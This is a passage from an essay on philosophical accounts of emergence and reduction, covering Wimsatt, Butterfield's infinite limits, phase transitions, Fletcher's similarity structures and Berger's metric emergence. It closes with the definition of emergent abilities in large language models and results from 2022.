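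### Wimsatt's conditions of aggregativity

The philosopher William Wimsatt had already proposed a test of emergence that does not mention phase portraits. Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity*, treats a property as emergent if it depends on how the parts of a system are organised, which he considers compatible with reduction. A property that is nothing more than the sum of its parts is aggregative, and it has to meet four conditions:

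1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or replaces them with equivalent ones.
2. It stays qualitatively similar when someone adds or removes parts.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it back together.
4. The parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in ways that affect it.

The mass of a heap of stones meets all four conditions. *The Material Mind* gives examples of properties that violate some of them. A gene's activity depends on where it sits relative to a control sequence, which violates the first condition, and a stone arch collapses when it loses a stone, which violates the second. But the transparency of a quartz crystal meets both, since the crystal stays transparent when its molecules change places or when it loses a few, though no single molecule is transparent. Kistler therefore thinks that the fourth condition is the only one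 violated in every case of emergence, and that violating it is not enough to make a property emergent.

The second condition relies on qualitative similarity without defining it, and Rueger proposes topological equivalence as the definition. He also connects the first condition to structural stability. Replacing a resistor with a similar one changes the damping slightly. If the phase portrait stays topologically equivalent after this change, the behaviour meets the first condition. Otherwise, the system is structurally unstable and the behaviour is emergent.

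This connection is weaker than Rueger suggests. The unstable system is the undamped circuit, but the emergent property belongs to the damped one. At $\eta = 0.5$ the limit cycle easily survives swapping a resistor for a similar one, so by this test it looks aggregative. Yet it still depends on how the circuit is organised, because most rewirings of the same components would destroy it. Wimsatt's first condition covers both rearranging and replacing parts, while a small change in one parameter represents only replacement.

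Under Rueger's diachronic definition, a qualitative change in behaviour is itself the emergence of something over time. Kistler instead takes the change as evidence about the property that changes. He argues that if small quantitative changes in the molecules of a gas can change its overall behaviour qualitatively, that behaviour must differ in kind from the properties of the molecules, even when nothing is changing.

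Rueger and Kistler also disagree about whether emergence requires irreducibility. Rueger (2006), in *Functional reduction and emergence in the physical sciences*, argued that a standard philosophical model of reduction fails for some physical properties at different spatial scales. Kistler (2006), in *Reduction and emergence in the physical sciences*, replied that Rueger was using tools meant for theories at a single level, and that it makes no sense to ascribe a property like thermal conductivity to individual atoms. He also argued that a property that fails Wimsatt's conditions need not also be irreducible to be emergent.

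## Novelty that appears in a limit

Butterfield also holds that emergent behaviour can be reducible. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, he calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust relative to a comparison class. Behaviour is novel, roughly, if it cannot be defined in terms of the comparison class or has features that the class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same when the choice of class, or the assumptions about it, change. He equates reduction with deduction, which can use definitions that link the vocabularies of two theories, such as a definition of temperature in terms of molecular motion.

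Emergence and reduction, understood in this way, pull against each other. A valid deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, so it is unclear how anyone could deduce something novel. Butterfield's answer is to take a limit first. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, considers systems with a parameter N, such as the number of atoms in a magnet, and makes two main claims:

1. If we let N go to infinity, we can deduce behaviour that is novel in a strict sense. We cannot deduce it if we keep to finite N.
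2. A weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour occurs at finite N, and only this weaker form is physically real.

He thinks this explains some of the controversy over reduction. People who have the strict behaviour in mind but allow only finite systems will call it irreducible, while people who allow the limit can deduce it.

### Poincaré's roulette wheel

The simplest of Butterfield's four examples comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. A roulette wheel has N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and stops with one arc opposite a pointer. We do not know how the croupier spins the wheel or how friction slows it, so the wheel may favour some positions. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of its stopping at angle $x$, and suppose only that the slope of $f$ never exceeds some number $M$ in size. Poincaré proved that the probability of red approaches one half as N goes to infinity,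 however large $M$ is.

The reason is that neighbouring arcs have nearly equal chances. Each arc has width $2\pi/N$, so $f$ changes by at most $2\pi M/N$ between a point in a red arc and the matching point in the next black one. The probabilities of the two arcs therefore differ by at most $M(2\pi/N)^2$. Adding up the N/2 pairs gives

$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{\pi^2 M}{N}$$

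If the density follows a cosine curve from twice the average at one point of the wheel to zero on the opposite side, $M$ is about 0.16. The bound then puts the probability of red between 46.9 and 53.1 percent with 50 arcs, and between 49.2 and 50.8 percent with 200.

The equal chances are robust, because they follow from a huge range of possible biases. Butterfield concedes that the equal chances themselves are not surprising, but he finds it surprising that one can deduce them from an almost arbitrary density. If N is finite and we put no limit on $M$, the deduction fails, because the number of arcs needed depends on the bias and no finite number is enough for every bias. For example, a wheel with 50 arcs and a hidden brake that grips at the red ones could stop at red 99 percent of the time.

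Butterfield suggests that in a casino, about 50 arcs and 5 to 15 revolutions per second bring the chances close enough to equal that gamblers cannot tell the difference. The acceptable difference depends on the purpose, and he leaves casino owners to set it. Strict novelty therefore requires an infinite limit, but the weaker kind can appear before the limit once someone chooses a tolerance.

Eberhard Hopf took a different limit. He kept the number of arcs fixed and considered faster and faster spins, and the probability again tended to one half. There is no infinite system at either limit, since nobody can divide a circle into infinitely many equal arcs or spin a wheel infinitely fast.

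### A curve that steepens into a step

In other cases, what we find at the limit differs in kind from everything before it. Butterfield illustrates this with a sequence of functions $g_N$. Each equals −1 up to $x = -1/N$, rises in a straight line to +1 at $x = 1/N$, and stays there. A smooth version of the same idea is

$$f_N(x) = \tanh(Nx)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at $x = 0$. As $N$ grows, $f_N$ becomes steeper and approaches, at each fixed $x$, a step function that is −1 for negative $x$, 0 at zero and 1 for positive $x$. The convergence is pointwise but not uniform, because each $f_N$ is continuous and the step function is not.

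Just to the right of zero, the step is already at 1 while the curve is still close to 0. The largest gap between them is therefore 1 for every N. (Strictly, the gap comes as near to 1 as we like without reaching it.) The area between the curve and the step, on the other hand, shrinks:

$$2\int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - \tanh(Nx)\bigr)\,dx = \frac{2\ln 2}{N}$$

| N | Value of the curve at x = 0.01 | Largest gap from the step | Area between curve and step |
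|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.0139 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00139 |

If we measure distance by the largest gap, $\tanh(1000x)$ is no closer to the step than $\tanh(x)$ or a flat line at zero. No continuous curve can get closer by this measure, because its single value at zero is at least 1 away from the step's value on one side or the other. But if we measure distance by the area between the curves, $\tanh(kx)$ gets as close to the step as we like as $k$ grows.

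Whether the jump counts as novel therefore depends on how distance between curves is measured. If distance is the largest gap between them, no continuous curve gets arbitrarily close to the step, and the jump looks like a novelty that no finite N approximates. If it is the area between them, the jump is the end point of a gradual process, and a large finite N already gives nearly all of it.

Butterfield notes that his functions converge pointwise and not uniformly, but he does not compare distances in this way. He introduces a second quantity that is 0 if a function is continuous and 1 if it is not, so it is 0 for every finite N and 1 at the limit. He argues that the limit seems mysterious only to someone who looks at this yes-or-no quantity and ignores the functions themselves. As N grows, $g_N$ differs from the step over an ever smaller range of $x$, so the step gives accurate predictions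 almost everywhere. This defence seems to need a standard like the area distance, because the largest gap between $g_N$ and the step never shrinks. Fletcher later formalised Butterfield's account and made the choice of standard explicit.

### Phase transitions in finite systems

A magnet behaves much like the steepening curve. Physicists often model it as a collection of spins, tiny magnets that each point either up (+1) or down (−1). In statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from that of its particles, a state $s$ with energy $H(s)$ at temperature $T$ has probability

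$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-H(s)/kT}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-H(s)/kT}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The sum $Z$ is called the partition function, and the free energy is $F = -kT\ln Z$. Physicists calculate the magnetisation, the average value of the spins, from the slope of the free energy as the external magnetic field changes.

For a single spin, the average is $\tanh h$, where $h$ measures the strength of the field relative to the temperature. If N spins are locked together so that they all point the same way, the group has only two states, with weights $e^{Nh}$ and $e^{-Nh}$, and the average becomes $\tanh(Nh)$. Below a critical temperature, spins in a real magnet tend strongly to align with their neighbours, though they are not locked. Butterfield uses the Ising model, in which each spin interacts with its nearest neighbours, and the magnetisation also flips more steeply as N grows.

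This smoothing of a jump in a finite system is known as finite-size rounding. It is tiny for any ordinary object. With 10²³ locked spins at room temperature, each as strong as an electron's, about three quarters of the flip takes place in fields ten thousand trillion times weaker than the Earth's. (A real magnet also tends to stay stuck in its old direction for a while, so the flip lags behind the field.)

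A steep flip is not strictly a phase transition, though, because thermodynamics represents a phase transition as a singularity of the free energy, a point where it is not analytic. A function is analytic at a point if a power series gives its values nearby, which rules out jumps and kinks. For finitely many spins, $Z$ is a finite sum of exponentials, so it is analytic and positive, and its logarithm is analytic too. Only an infinite system can have a singularity. Butterfield accepts this argument but says it is not a rigorous theorem, since it relies on assumptions that hold widely but not always. Physicists took some time to agree on it, and Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals.

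The singularity in the locked-spin example comes from the zeros of the partition function, $2\cosh(Nh)$. These zeros all lie at imaginary values of the field $h$, and the nearest to the real line, $\pm i\pi/2N$, approach $h = 0$ as $N$ grows. In the theory that Yang and Lee began in 1952, a phase transition can happen only at a point that zeros come arbitrarily close to as the system grows.

The free energy per spin, divided by $kT$, is $-\ln(2\cosh Nh)/N$. As $N$ grows, it converges to $-|h|$, which has a kink at zero. The largest gap between the two is $\ln 2/N$, so the free energy approaches its singular limit in the largest-gap distance, but its slope, which gives the magnetisation, does not. Whether a finite magnet comes close to a phase transition therefore depends on both the quantity compared and the distance used.

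The philosopher Craig Callender posed a puzzle about phase transitions using four statements that cannot all be true: real systems, such as a kettle of water, contain finitely many molecules; real systems display phase transitions, such as boiling; phase transitions occur when the partition function has a singularity; and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions using the partition function. Callender rejects the third statement and thinks that people who insist on it take thermodynamics too seriously. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) also discusses the puzzle.

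Under Paul Mainwood's solution, which Butterfield endorses, a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. We can add that N must be large enough, since otherwise four spins in a square would qualify. "Large enough" is vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) similarly compares systems of increasing size to see whether they converge towards the infinite one, and treats transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities". Theories of machine learning can also use large-system limits. For example, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a phase transition in the training of a small network.

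Mainwood's proposal applies only where an infinite limit exists. According to *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011), most systems lack a well-defined one, and some physicists have developed accounts of phase transitions that don't use it. Butterfield also points out that the models become unrealistic long before the infinite limit. For example, the Ising model leaves out gravity, but a magnet with as many atoms as the Sun would collapse under its own weight.

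### The dispute over singular limits

A limit is singular, as the term is used here, if the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour on the way to it. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues that physicists cannot do without such limits. He holds that the difference between a liquid and a gas is a real discontinuity, and that describing it faithfully requires a real singularity in the mathematics. He does not accept that a finite system is close enough: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." In the tanh example, this amounts to replacing the area distance with a standard by which no continuous curve approximates a step.

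His other example is a dripping tap. When a drop breaks off, one body of water becomes two, which is a change of topology. The Navier–Stokes equations, which treat water as a continuous fluid, develop a singularity as the neck of the drop thins to nothing. Close to the break, the neck changes in scale but not in shape. Water thrown up by a wave would break in the same way. The equations must fail at the molecular scale, but Jens Eggers showed that one can continue their solution past the break without molecular detail. This is good evidence that the continuous description explains the shape of the drop, but weaker evidence that the discontinuity is real, since Batterman grants that there is none at the molecular level.

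Butterfield replies that a boiling kettle would need infinitely many degrees of freedom to really have a singularity, and its atoms provide only finitely many. Something else in the physics, such as the electromagnetic field, might provide infinitely many, but the evidence suggests that the field is not involved in phase transitions. He also quotes later passages in which Batterman admits to having spoken "rather sloppily" of genuine physical singularities. Butterfield thinks infinite limits need no justification beyond being mathematically convenient and accurate enough, which is also why engineers treat steel as continuous.

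Butterfield also doesn't think that singular limits define emergence. The roulette wheel has emergent behaviour without a singular limit. As an example of a singular limit without emergence, he cites Andrew Wayne's argument about the van der Pol oscillator, Rueger's own example. Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, argues that we can fully explain the oscillator's higher-level properties in lower-level terms even though the limit is singular. Butterfield adds a geometrical case, which we can illustrate with the Cantor set. Remove the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After any finite number of steps, what remains is a set of segments, with topological dimension 1. In the limit, only separate points remain, with topological dimension 0. Butterfield sees no emergence in this jump in dimension.

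Batterman's best reply concerns the renormalisation group, a method for studying matter near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. As a magnet warms towards that temperature, its magnetisation shrinks as a power of the difference between the two temperatures. Mean field theory, a simpler method which assumes each spin responds only to the average of the others, predicts an exponent of 1/2. The measured exponent is about 0.325, and the difference between liquid and vapour densities in some fluids shrinks with the same exponent near their critical point. To explain this agreement, physicists replace each small block of spins with a single spin, rescale, and repeat. The descriptions of systems with very different details then approach the same fixed point, which is a description that the procedure leaves unchanged.

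If each step replaces a block of eight spins with one, a magnet of 10²³ spins is reduced to a single spin after about 25 steps, so the procedure can continue indefinitely only in an infinite system. Batterman (2017), in *Philosophical Implications of Kadanoff’s Work on the Renormalization Group*, therefore challenges anyone who calls the infinite limit a convenience to say how one could find the fixed point without it, even by a less convenient method. He has seen no sketch of such a method.

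This challenge counts against the word "convenient" much more than against Butterfield's main position. Butterfield already accepts that we need the limit to deduce the strict form of the novelty. But he denies that the limit is physically real, and a calculation can require an infinite system even though no magnet is infinite. Lavis and colleagues combine the renormalisation group with a theory of how the results change with system size, and use both to describe large finite systems.

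*Confusions over Reduction and Emergence*, a web page from the University of Pittsburgh, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It treats reduction as a relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, and emergence as a relation between systems with few components and systems with many. A phase transition can then be both reducible in the first sense and emergent in the second.

### Emergence without a limit

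All four of Butterfield's examples involve limits, so they might show only that emergence and reduction are compatible in such cases. Crowther (2014) considers this possible objection in *Appearing Out of Nowhere* and replies that his central conclusion survives, because one good example is enough to show that emergence does not always exclude reduction. Butterfield denies that emergence always involves a limit, but his examples leave open whether emergent behaviour that we can deduce always requires one. Crowther hopes her own cases will show that it does not.

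She calls a large-scale theory emergent if it is novel and autonomous compared with the small-scale theory on which it depends, whether or not anyone can deduce it. Fluid dynamics, one of her examples, is novel because it describes pressure and flow rather than individual molecules. It is autonomous because fluids made of very different molecules obey the same equations, so little can be inferred from the equations about what a fluid consists of.

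Some philosophers, including Batterman in later work, tie emergence to many different systems sharing the same large-scale behaviour. Crowther objects that on such a view superconductivity (the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials) would not have been emergent while physicists knew of only one superconductor, and would have become emergent when they found another. Her own criterion requires only that the behaviour would survive a change in the small-scale details, which can be true of a single material.

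Like Rueger, Crowther distinguishes diachronic from synchronic novelty. She counts phase transitions such as boiling as diachronic and fluid dynamics as synchronic.

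## Similarity structure and how its choice decides the verdict

The curve tanh(Nx) approaches a step by one measure of distance but not by another, so anyone who says that novel behaviour appears in a weaker form before the limit has to say what counts as close to the limit. Fletcher (2019), in *Similarity Structure and Emergent Properties*, makes this choice an explicit part of an account of emergence. He builds on Butterfield and defines emergence for properties represented in models, which are mathematical descriptions of the situations a theory allows. A theory of gases, for example, might have one model for each possible state of a gas. Fletcher adds a similarity structure, which is a structured set of similarity relations among the models and among their properties. His examples come from the physics of spacetime and of heat, but he intends the account for any science that uses mathematical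 models.

### Similarity as a system of neighbourhoods

Similarity structure generalises topology, so topology is the easiest place to start. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, describes a topology as a rule that gives every model $x$ a collection of sets called its neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood contains the models that are similar to $x$ by some standard. The rule has to meet four conditions:

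1. Every neighbourhood of $x$ contains $x$.
2. The overlap of two neighbourhoods of $x$ is also a neighbourhood of $x$.
3. Any set that contains a neighbourhood of $x$ is itself a neighbourhood of $x$.
4. Every neighbourhood $U$ of $x$ has within reach a neighbourhood $V$ of $x$ such that $U$ is also a neighbourhood of each member of $V$.

The fourth condition is the least obvious, and real measurements can violate it. Suppose our thermometer is accurate to 0.2 degrees, and we call two temperatures similar if they differ by less than that, with no finer standard available. Then 10.15 degrees is similar to 10, and 10.3 is similar to 10.15, but 10.3 is not similar to 10. The temperatures similar to 10 don't include everything similar to 10.15, so the fourth condition fails. Dropping this condition gives a pretopology, which Fletcher thinks has some advantages for representing similarity of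 finite precision. An ordinary topology suits an ideal in which we can always measure more finely.

A property of a model is stable if all models in some neighbourhood of that model share it. Under Fletcher's principle of stability, we may infer that a real system has a property because its model does only if the property is stable in an appropriate topology on an appropriate class of models. He traces the idea to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that infinitely many exact values fit any one measurement. If some of the models that fit our measurements have a property and others lack it, we cannot determine from the measurements whether the system has it.

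### A staircase and a diagonal

A constructed example shows how the choice of similarity can change a verdict about novelty. It uses an illustrative test that is not one of Fletcher's definitions. The test compares a model that has some property with a class of models that lack it. If models in the class come arbitrarily close to that model, and their properties come arbitrarily close to its property, then a weaker form of the property already occurs within the class, as Butterfield requires. Otherwise, we call the property strictly novel.

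Suppose someone walks from one corner of a square kilometre to the opposite corner along streets that run only north and east. A route with N steps goes 1/N km east, then 1/N km north, and so on.

| Route | Largest distance from the diagonal | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 707 m | 2 km |
| 10 steps | 71 m | 2 km |
| 100 steps | 7 m | 2 km |
| 1,000 steps | 0.7 m | 2 km |
| Straight diagonal | 0 m | 1.41 km |

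If we compare routes by position, the staircases come as close to the diagonal as we like. But every staircase is 2 km long, so their lengths don't approach the diagonal's length, which is therefore strictly novel.

Suppose we keep the same routes but compare lengths more coarsely, so that any two lengths less than 1 km apart count as similar. Then 2 km is similar to 1.41 km, and nothing is novel. If we instead compare routes more finely, by direction as well as position, no staircase comes close to the diagonal, because a walker on the staircase is always heading 45 degrees away from the diagonal, however small the steps are.

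The test concerns approximation, whereas Chalmers defines strong emergence in terms of deduction. The diagonal's length follows from Pythagoras's theorem, so it isn't strongly emergent in his sense, whichever similarity is chosen. But Rueger treats reduction as uniform convergence, and on that view the choice of similarity can determine whether a property is reducible.

### Simultaneity in Newton's theory and in relativity

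Physicists face a similar choice when they compare theories of space and time. In Newton's theory, all observers agree about which distant events are simultaneous. In special relativity they don't. If two events a distance $d$ apart are simultaneous for one observer, someone moving at speed $v$ along the line between them will find that they happen at times that differ by

$$\Delta t = \frac{vd/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

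where $c$ is the speed of light. For a passenger in an airliner at 250 metres per second, two such events on opposite sides of the Earth are about 35 billionths of a second apart. Distance makes the effect larger. Someone who walks towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, will disagree by about four days with someone standing still about what is happening there now.

Newton's theory is often described as the limit of relativity as $c$ goes to infinity. If we compare the theories over a bounded region and for speeds below some fixed value, the disagreement about simultaneity shrinks uniformly to zero, so absolute simultaneity has a close approximation before the limit. It has no such approximation if we compare them over unlimited distances, because however large $c$ is, two people walking past each other will disagree by a year about when sufficiently distant events happen.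 By the staircase test, absolute simultaneity is therefore strictly novel only in the second comparison.

It is also unclear what it means for a constant of nature to grow. Fletcher (2014), in *Similarity and Spacetime*, distinguishes two readings of the limit of general relativity, the theory that adds gravity. On what he calls the counterfactual reading, the speed of light increases while the relative speeds of observers stay the same. On the factual reading, the speed of light stays fixed while observers move ever more slowly relative to one another. The factual reading better explains why Newton's theory works in our world, where the speed of light is fixed and most things around us move slowly.

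### Emergence over time

Rueger and Crowther separate synchronic from diachronic emergence. Fletcher, in his companion paper on diachronic emergence, argues that the two differ only in how they mark out the domains the theories apply to. In a synchronic case, one theory might describe a gas as molecules and another the same gas at the same moment by its pressure. In a diachronic case, one theory might describe a circuit before someone turns up the damping and another the same circuit afterwards. We can ask the same questions about similarity in both cases.

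This helps when it is unclear which kind of emergence is involved. In some approaches to quantum gravity, spacetime itself emerges from something that is not in space or time, and it is hard to say whether that something exists "earlier" or "at the same time". Fletcher applies his account to this case without settling the matter. *As below, so before* (2020) instead replaces the two kinds with broader ones, a relation between levels and one within a single level.

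One of Fletcher's case studies is finite periodicity in the van der Pol oscillator, meaning that the motion repeats after a finite time. We can see why similarity matters here by applying two standards from Fletcher's work on stability. Both compare histories, the complete courses a system's motion can take. Two histories are similar by the bounded-time standard if their positions and velocities stay close up to some finite time, and by the all-time standard only if they stay close forever.

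Fletcher illustrates the difference with a falling particle whose acceleration is constant. Changing its initial velocity by 1 millimetre per second changes its position by a centimetre after ten seconds and by a kilometre after a million seconds, or about 12 days. A small enough change in the starting state always gives a similar history by the bounded-time standard, but no change in velocity is small enough by the all-time standard, because the difference in position grows without limit.

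The same two standards can give different verdicts on the undamped van der Pol circuit. If the class of models contains only undamped circuits, repetition is stable by either standard, because all their motions repeat. Most motions of slightly damped circuits never exactly repeat, and they can stay close to the undamped motion for any fixed time but not forever. If the class also includes these circuits, repetition is stable by the all-time standard but not by the bounded-time standard. The verdict therefore depends on which circuits we consider possible as well as on how we compare them.

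Fletcher's other case study is the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in a very thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field near absolute zero. The electrons together behave as if they were made of quasiparticles, some of which carry a third of an electron's charge. Theorists describe these quasiparticles as two-dimensional. In a plane, a loop around a particle can't shrink to a point without crossing the particle, but in a layer with any thickness at all, we can lift the loop over the particle and then shrink it. A very thin layer is therefore close to a plane if we compare distances, but not if we compare which loops can shrink. No real layer has zero thickness, so anyone who claims that the quasiparticles are emergent has to account for this difference.

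### Is emergence an artefact of the choice?

Someone can choose a similarity structure to get whichever verdict they want, and the four conditions for a topology don't prevent this. They allow a topology in which every model is similar only to itself, so that nothing approaches anything else and every property that the comparison class lacks is strictly novel. They also allow one in which the only neighbourhood is the whole class of models, so that every model is similar to every other. If we treat properties in the same way, nothing is novel.

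Philosophers have raised a related problem with the idea that a good model is similar to the thing it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Ronald Giere pointed out that this idea is empty until someone specifies which respects and degrees of similarity matter. That choice depends on the problem and its scientific context, and can't be settled on purely philosophical grounds.

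Fletcher replies that a choice of similarity needs a justification, which the purpose and physics of a case can provide. He developed this view for general relativity. In the 1960s, Stephen Hawking, Roger Penrose and Robert Geroch proved that singularities, where spacetime breaks down, occur under much more general conditions than physicists had thought. Geroch then asked how common they are. He imagined a sheet of paper on which each point stands for one solution of Einstein's equations, with all the singular solutions blackened. The sheet might be mostly black, grey all over, or a patchwork. The answer depends on which solutions are near one another, and infinitely many topologies could define that nearness.

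Fletcher (2014) argues in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory* that the type of problem should guide the choice of topology, though some physicists had hoped for a single correct one. In response to Geroch's complaint that a commonly used topology gives counterintuitive results, Fletcher proves that no topology can meet a strong version of Geroch's demands, then constructs one that meets a slightly weaker version. This is good evidence that the choice is not simply a matter of taste, because demands that each seemed reasonable can be mathematically impossible to meet together.

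Fletcher's general rule, in *The Principle of Stability*, is that the topology should encode all and only the properties that make a difference in the context. He uses it to resolve an apparent conflict between Duhem and the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Hadamard had studied a particle sliding without friction on a curved surface. By his later definition, the problem of finding its path is "well-posed", which requires among other things that a small change in the starting state makes only a small change in the path. Yet Duhem used the same problem as an example of a prediction that no physicist could use, since the slightest change in the starting state can decide whether the particle stays nearby or escapes to infinity. Both were right, because Hadamard was implicitly comparing paths over bounded times, while Duhem was asking about all time. Fletcher thinks the bounded-time standard is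 better for inferences about the solar system, because astronomers can't observe the planets forever.

### How far the reply succeeds

Fletcher's rule excludes the two extreme topologies. If every model is similar only to itself, the topology includes differences that no measurement could detect, and if every model is similar to every other, it leaves out differences that matter. The rule also explains how two people can reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. In the staircase example, someone who wants to know which houses will hear a marching band should compare routes by position, while someone who pays the band by the kilometre should compare them by length, and for that purpose 2 km is not similar to 1.41 km.

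So the verdicts depend on a purpose, but they aren't arbitrary. Whether a shop is "nearby" also depends on whether we are walking or driving, but a shop 500 km away is not nearby for someone on foot. Once we fix the similarity, whether one set of models approaches another is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone knows or finds surprising. This probably won't satisfy someone like Wilson, who wants emergence itself to be independent of observers, because our purposes still determine which of these facts we call emergence.

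Appealing to context works less well when people disagree about which properties matter. Batterman and Butterfield disagree about whether a steep enough curve is close to a singular one. They study the same systems, such as boiling water and magnets, so appealing to context doesn't settle their disagreement.

The principle of stability supports Butterfield on one point. No instrument can distinguish a true singularity from a sufficiently steep curve, so if we compare models by what we can measure, having a singularity is not a stable property. We therefore can't infer from the infinite model that the kettle has one, but this doesn't show that it lacks one. Fletcher separates his principle from Butterfield's claim that only the weaker behaviour before the limit is physically real, a claim he classes as metaphysical or interpretive.

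Someone could also decide on a verdict first and then find a purpose to fit it. Fletcher (2018), in *Similarity Structure on Scientific Theories*, warns that selecting and justifying a similarity structure is not a matter of technical convenience and often involves great subtlety. One precaution is to state the similarity before checking the verdict, and then to try other similarities that would serve the same purpose. If the verdict changes, we should report that it depends on the choice of similarity.

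### Pascual-García's topology of observations

Pascual-García (2016), in *A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems*, starts from what an observer can measure. A "characteristic" is a possible value of a measured variable, and the "focus" is the set of all characteristics the observer considers. A "concept" is any non-empty set of characteristics from the focus, and its "extension" is the set of observed objects that have all of them. He uses "disjunction" to mean the set of characteristics that two concepts share, so the disjunction of "red and round" and "red and square" is "red".

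He uses disjunction to look for constraints, and tests the method on small artificial systems, including one with three bits. We can apply his definitions to Bar-Yam's three bits, of which an odd number must be ON, leaving four possible states. Every concept that specifies one bit applies to two of these states, and every concept that specifies two bits applies to exactly one, so nothing looks forbidden. The constraint shows up only when we specify all three bits, where half the concepts have an empty extension.

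Disjunction doesn't reveal the constraint either, because any two of the four states share exactly one characteristic and all four share none. If the third bit copied the second, any two states that agreed on the second bit would also agree on the third, and the constraint would be easy to spot.

Pascual-García found that his framework could not identify global constraints, which act on all the components at once. He takes this to link a limit on the observer's knowledge to a real feature of the system. He therefore proposes a definition of emergence strength that involves intervening in the system as well as observing it. In Bar-Yam's system, for example, flipping one bit forces another to change.

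But the failure depends on the focus. If the observer also records whether the number of ON bits is odd or even, all four states share the characteristic "odd", and a single disjunction reveals the constraint. Choosing a focus therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing a similarity. According to Pascual-García, an observer might settle on a particular resolution because the instruments can't measure more finely or because finer differences would hardly affect the description. Either reason could also justify a choice of similarity.

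### Metric and topological emergence

Berger's definition of "metric emergence" for dynamical systems yields a number. ("Metric" here does not refer to scores.) *Emergence in dynamical systems* (Berger, 2026) considers a map $f$ that repeatedly moves each point of a space to another point. For a starting point $x$, the empirical measure $e_n(x)$ records the share of the first $n$ steps that the moving point spends in each region. Berger compares two such records by the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each record as a pile of sand, this is the least average distance we must move the sand to turn one pile into the other.

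The metric emergence of the system at precision $\epsilon$ is the smallest number $N$ of probability measures $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ for which

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \int \min_{1 \le i \le N} d\bigl(e_n(x), \mu_i\bigr)\, d\mu(x) < \epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight given to each starting point. We want a short list of long-run patterns such that, on average over starting points, the actual pattern is within $\epsilon$ of one on the list.

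Two maps on a circle of circumference 1 illustrate this. If $f$ leaves every point where it is, each point has its own long-run pattern. The best list of N patterns uses evenly spaced points, and the average distance to the nearest is 1/(4N), so we need 3 patterns for a precision of 0.1 and 26 for 0.01. The doubling map moves the point at position $x$ to $2x$, subtracting 1 if the result is 1 or more. It is chaotic, but the path from nearly every starting point spends equal time in equal stretches of the circle, so one pattern is enough at any precision.

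Berger's measure counts how many different long-run behaviours a system has, so a map that leaves every point fixed has more emergence than a chaotic one. The measure uses no comparison class and does not track novelty. Berger calls emergence "high" if $N$ grows faster than any power of $1/\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which makes a full statistical description practically impossible to compute. He conjectures that high emergence is typical of many classes of smooth systems.

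Topological emergence, which Berger introduced with Jairo Bochi, is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover all the system's ergodic measures, the long-run patterns that are not mixtures of others. It includes patterns that almost no starting point follows. Under the doubling map, for example, a point at 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and one at 1/7 cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. There are so many such exceptional patterns that the number of balls grows roughly exponentially in $1/\epsilon$, as fast as is possible on a circle. The doubling map's topological emergence therefore has the highest possible rate of growth, even though its metric emergence is the lowest possible.

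The choice of distance matters here too. Measuring the circle in different units changes $N$ at each precision but not its rate of growth, so it doesn't affect whether emergence is "high". But suppose we replace the ordinary distance $r$ between two points with $1/(2 + \ln(1/r))$, which is also a legitimate distance and gives the circle the same topology. The map that leaves every point in place then needs about 600 patterns instead of 3 for a precision of 0.1, and about 13 million instead of 6 for a precision of 0.05. The number now grows roughly as $e^{1/\epsilon}$, so this map has high emergence even though it moves nothing.

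## What counts as an emergent ability in a language model

Unlike Berger's measure, the definition of emergence that machine-learning researchers use most requires comparing a model with others. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, count an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it.

Emergent abilities are associated with two features, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. Unpredictability means that the rise could not have been foreseen by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition requires only that small models lack the ability and large ones have it, so neither feature follows from it. An ability whose score rose from chance by one point with every doubling of scale would also meet the definition. A flat run of scores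 gives no warning of a later rise, but some other measurement might.

### The results of 2022

Much of the evidence came from few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few solved examples before the question and the model's parameters stay fixed. Wei and colleagues collected published results for models from about 2020 to 2022, so their figures show where abilities first appeared, not what current models can do.

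On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose clearly above it at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

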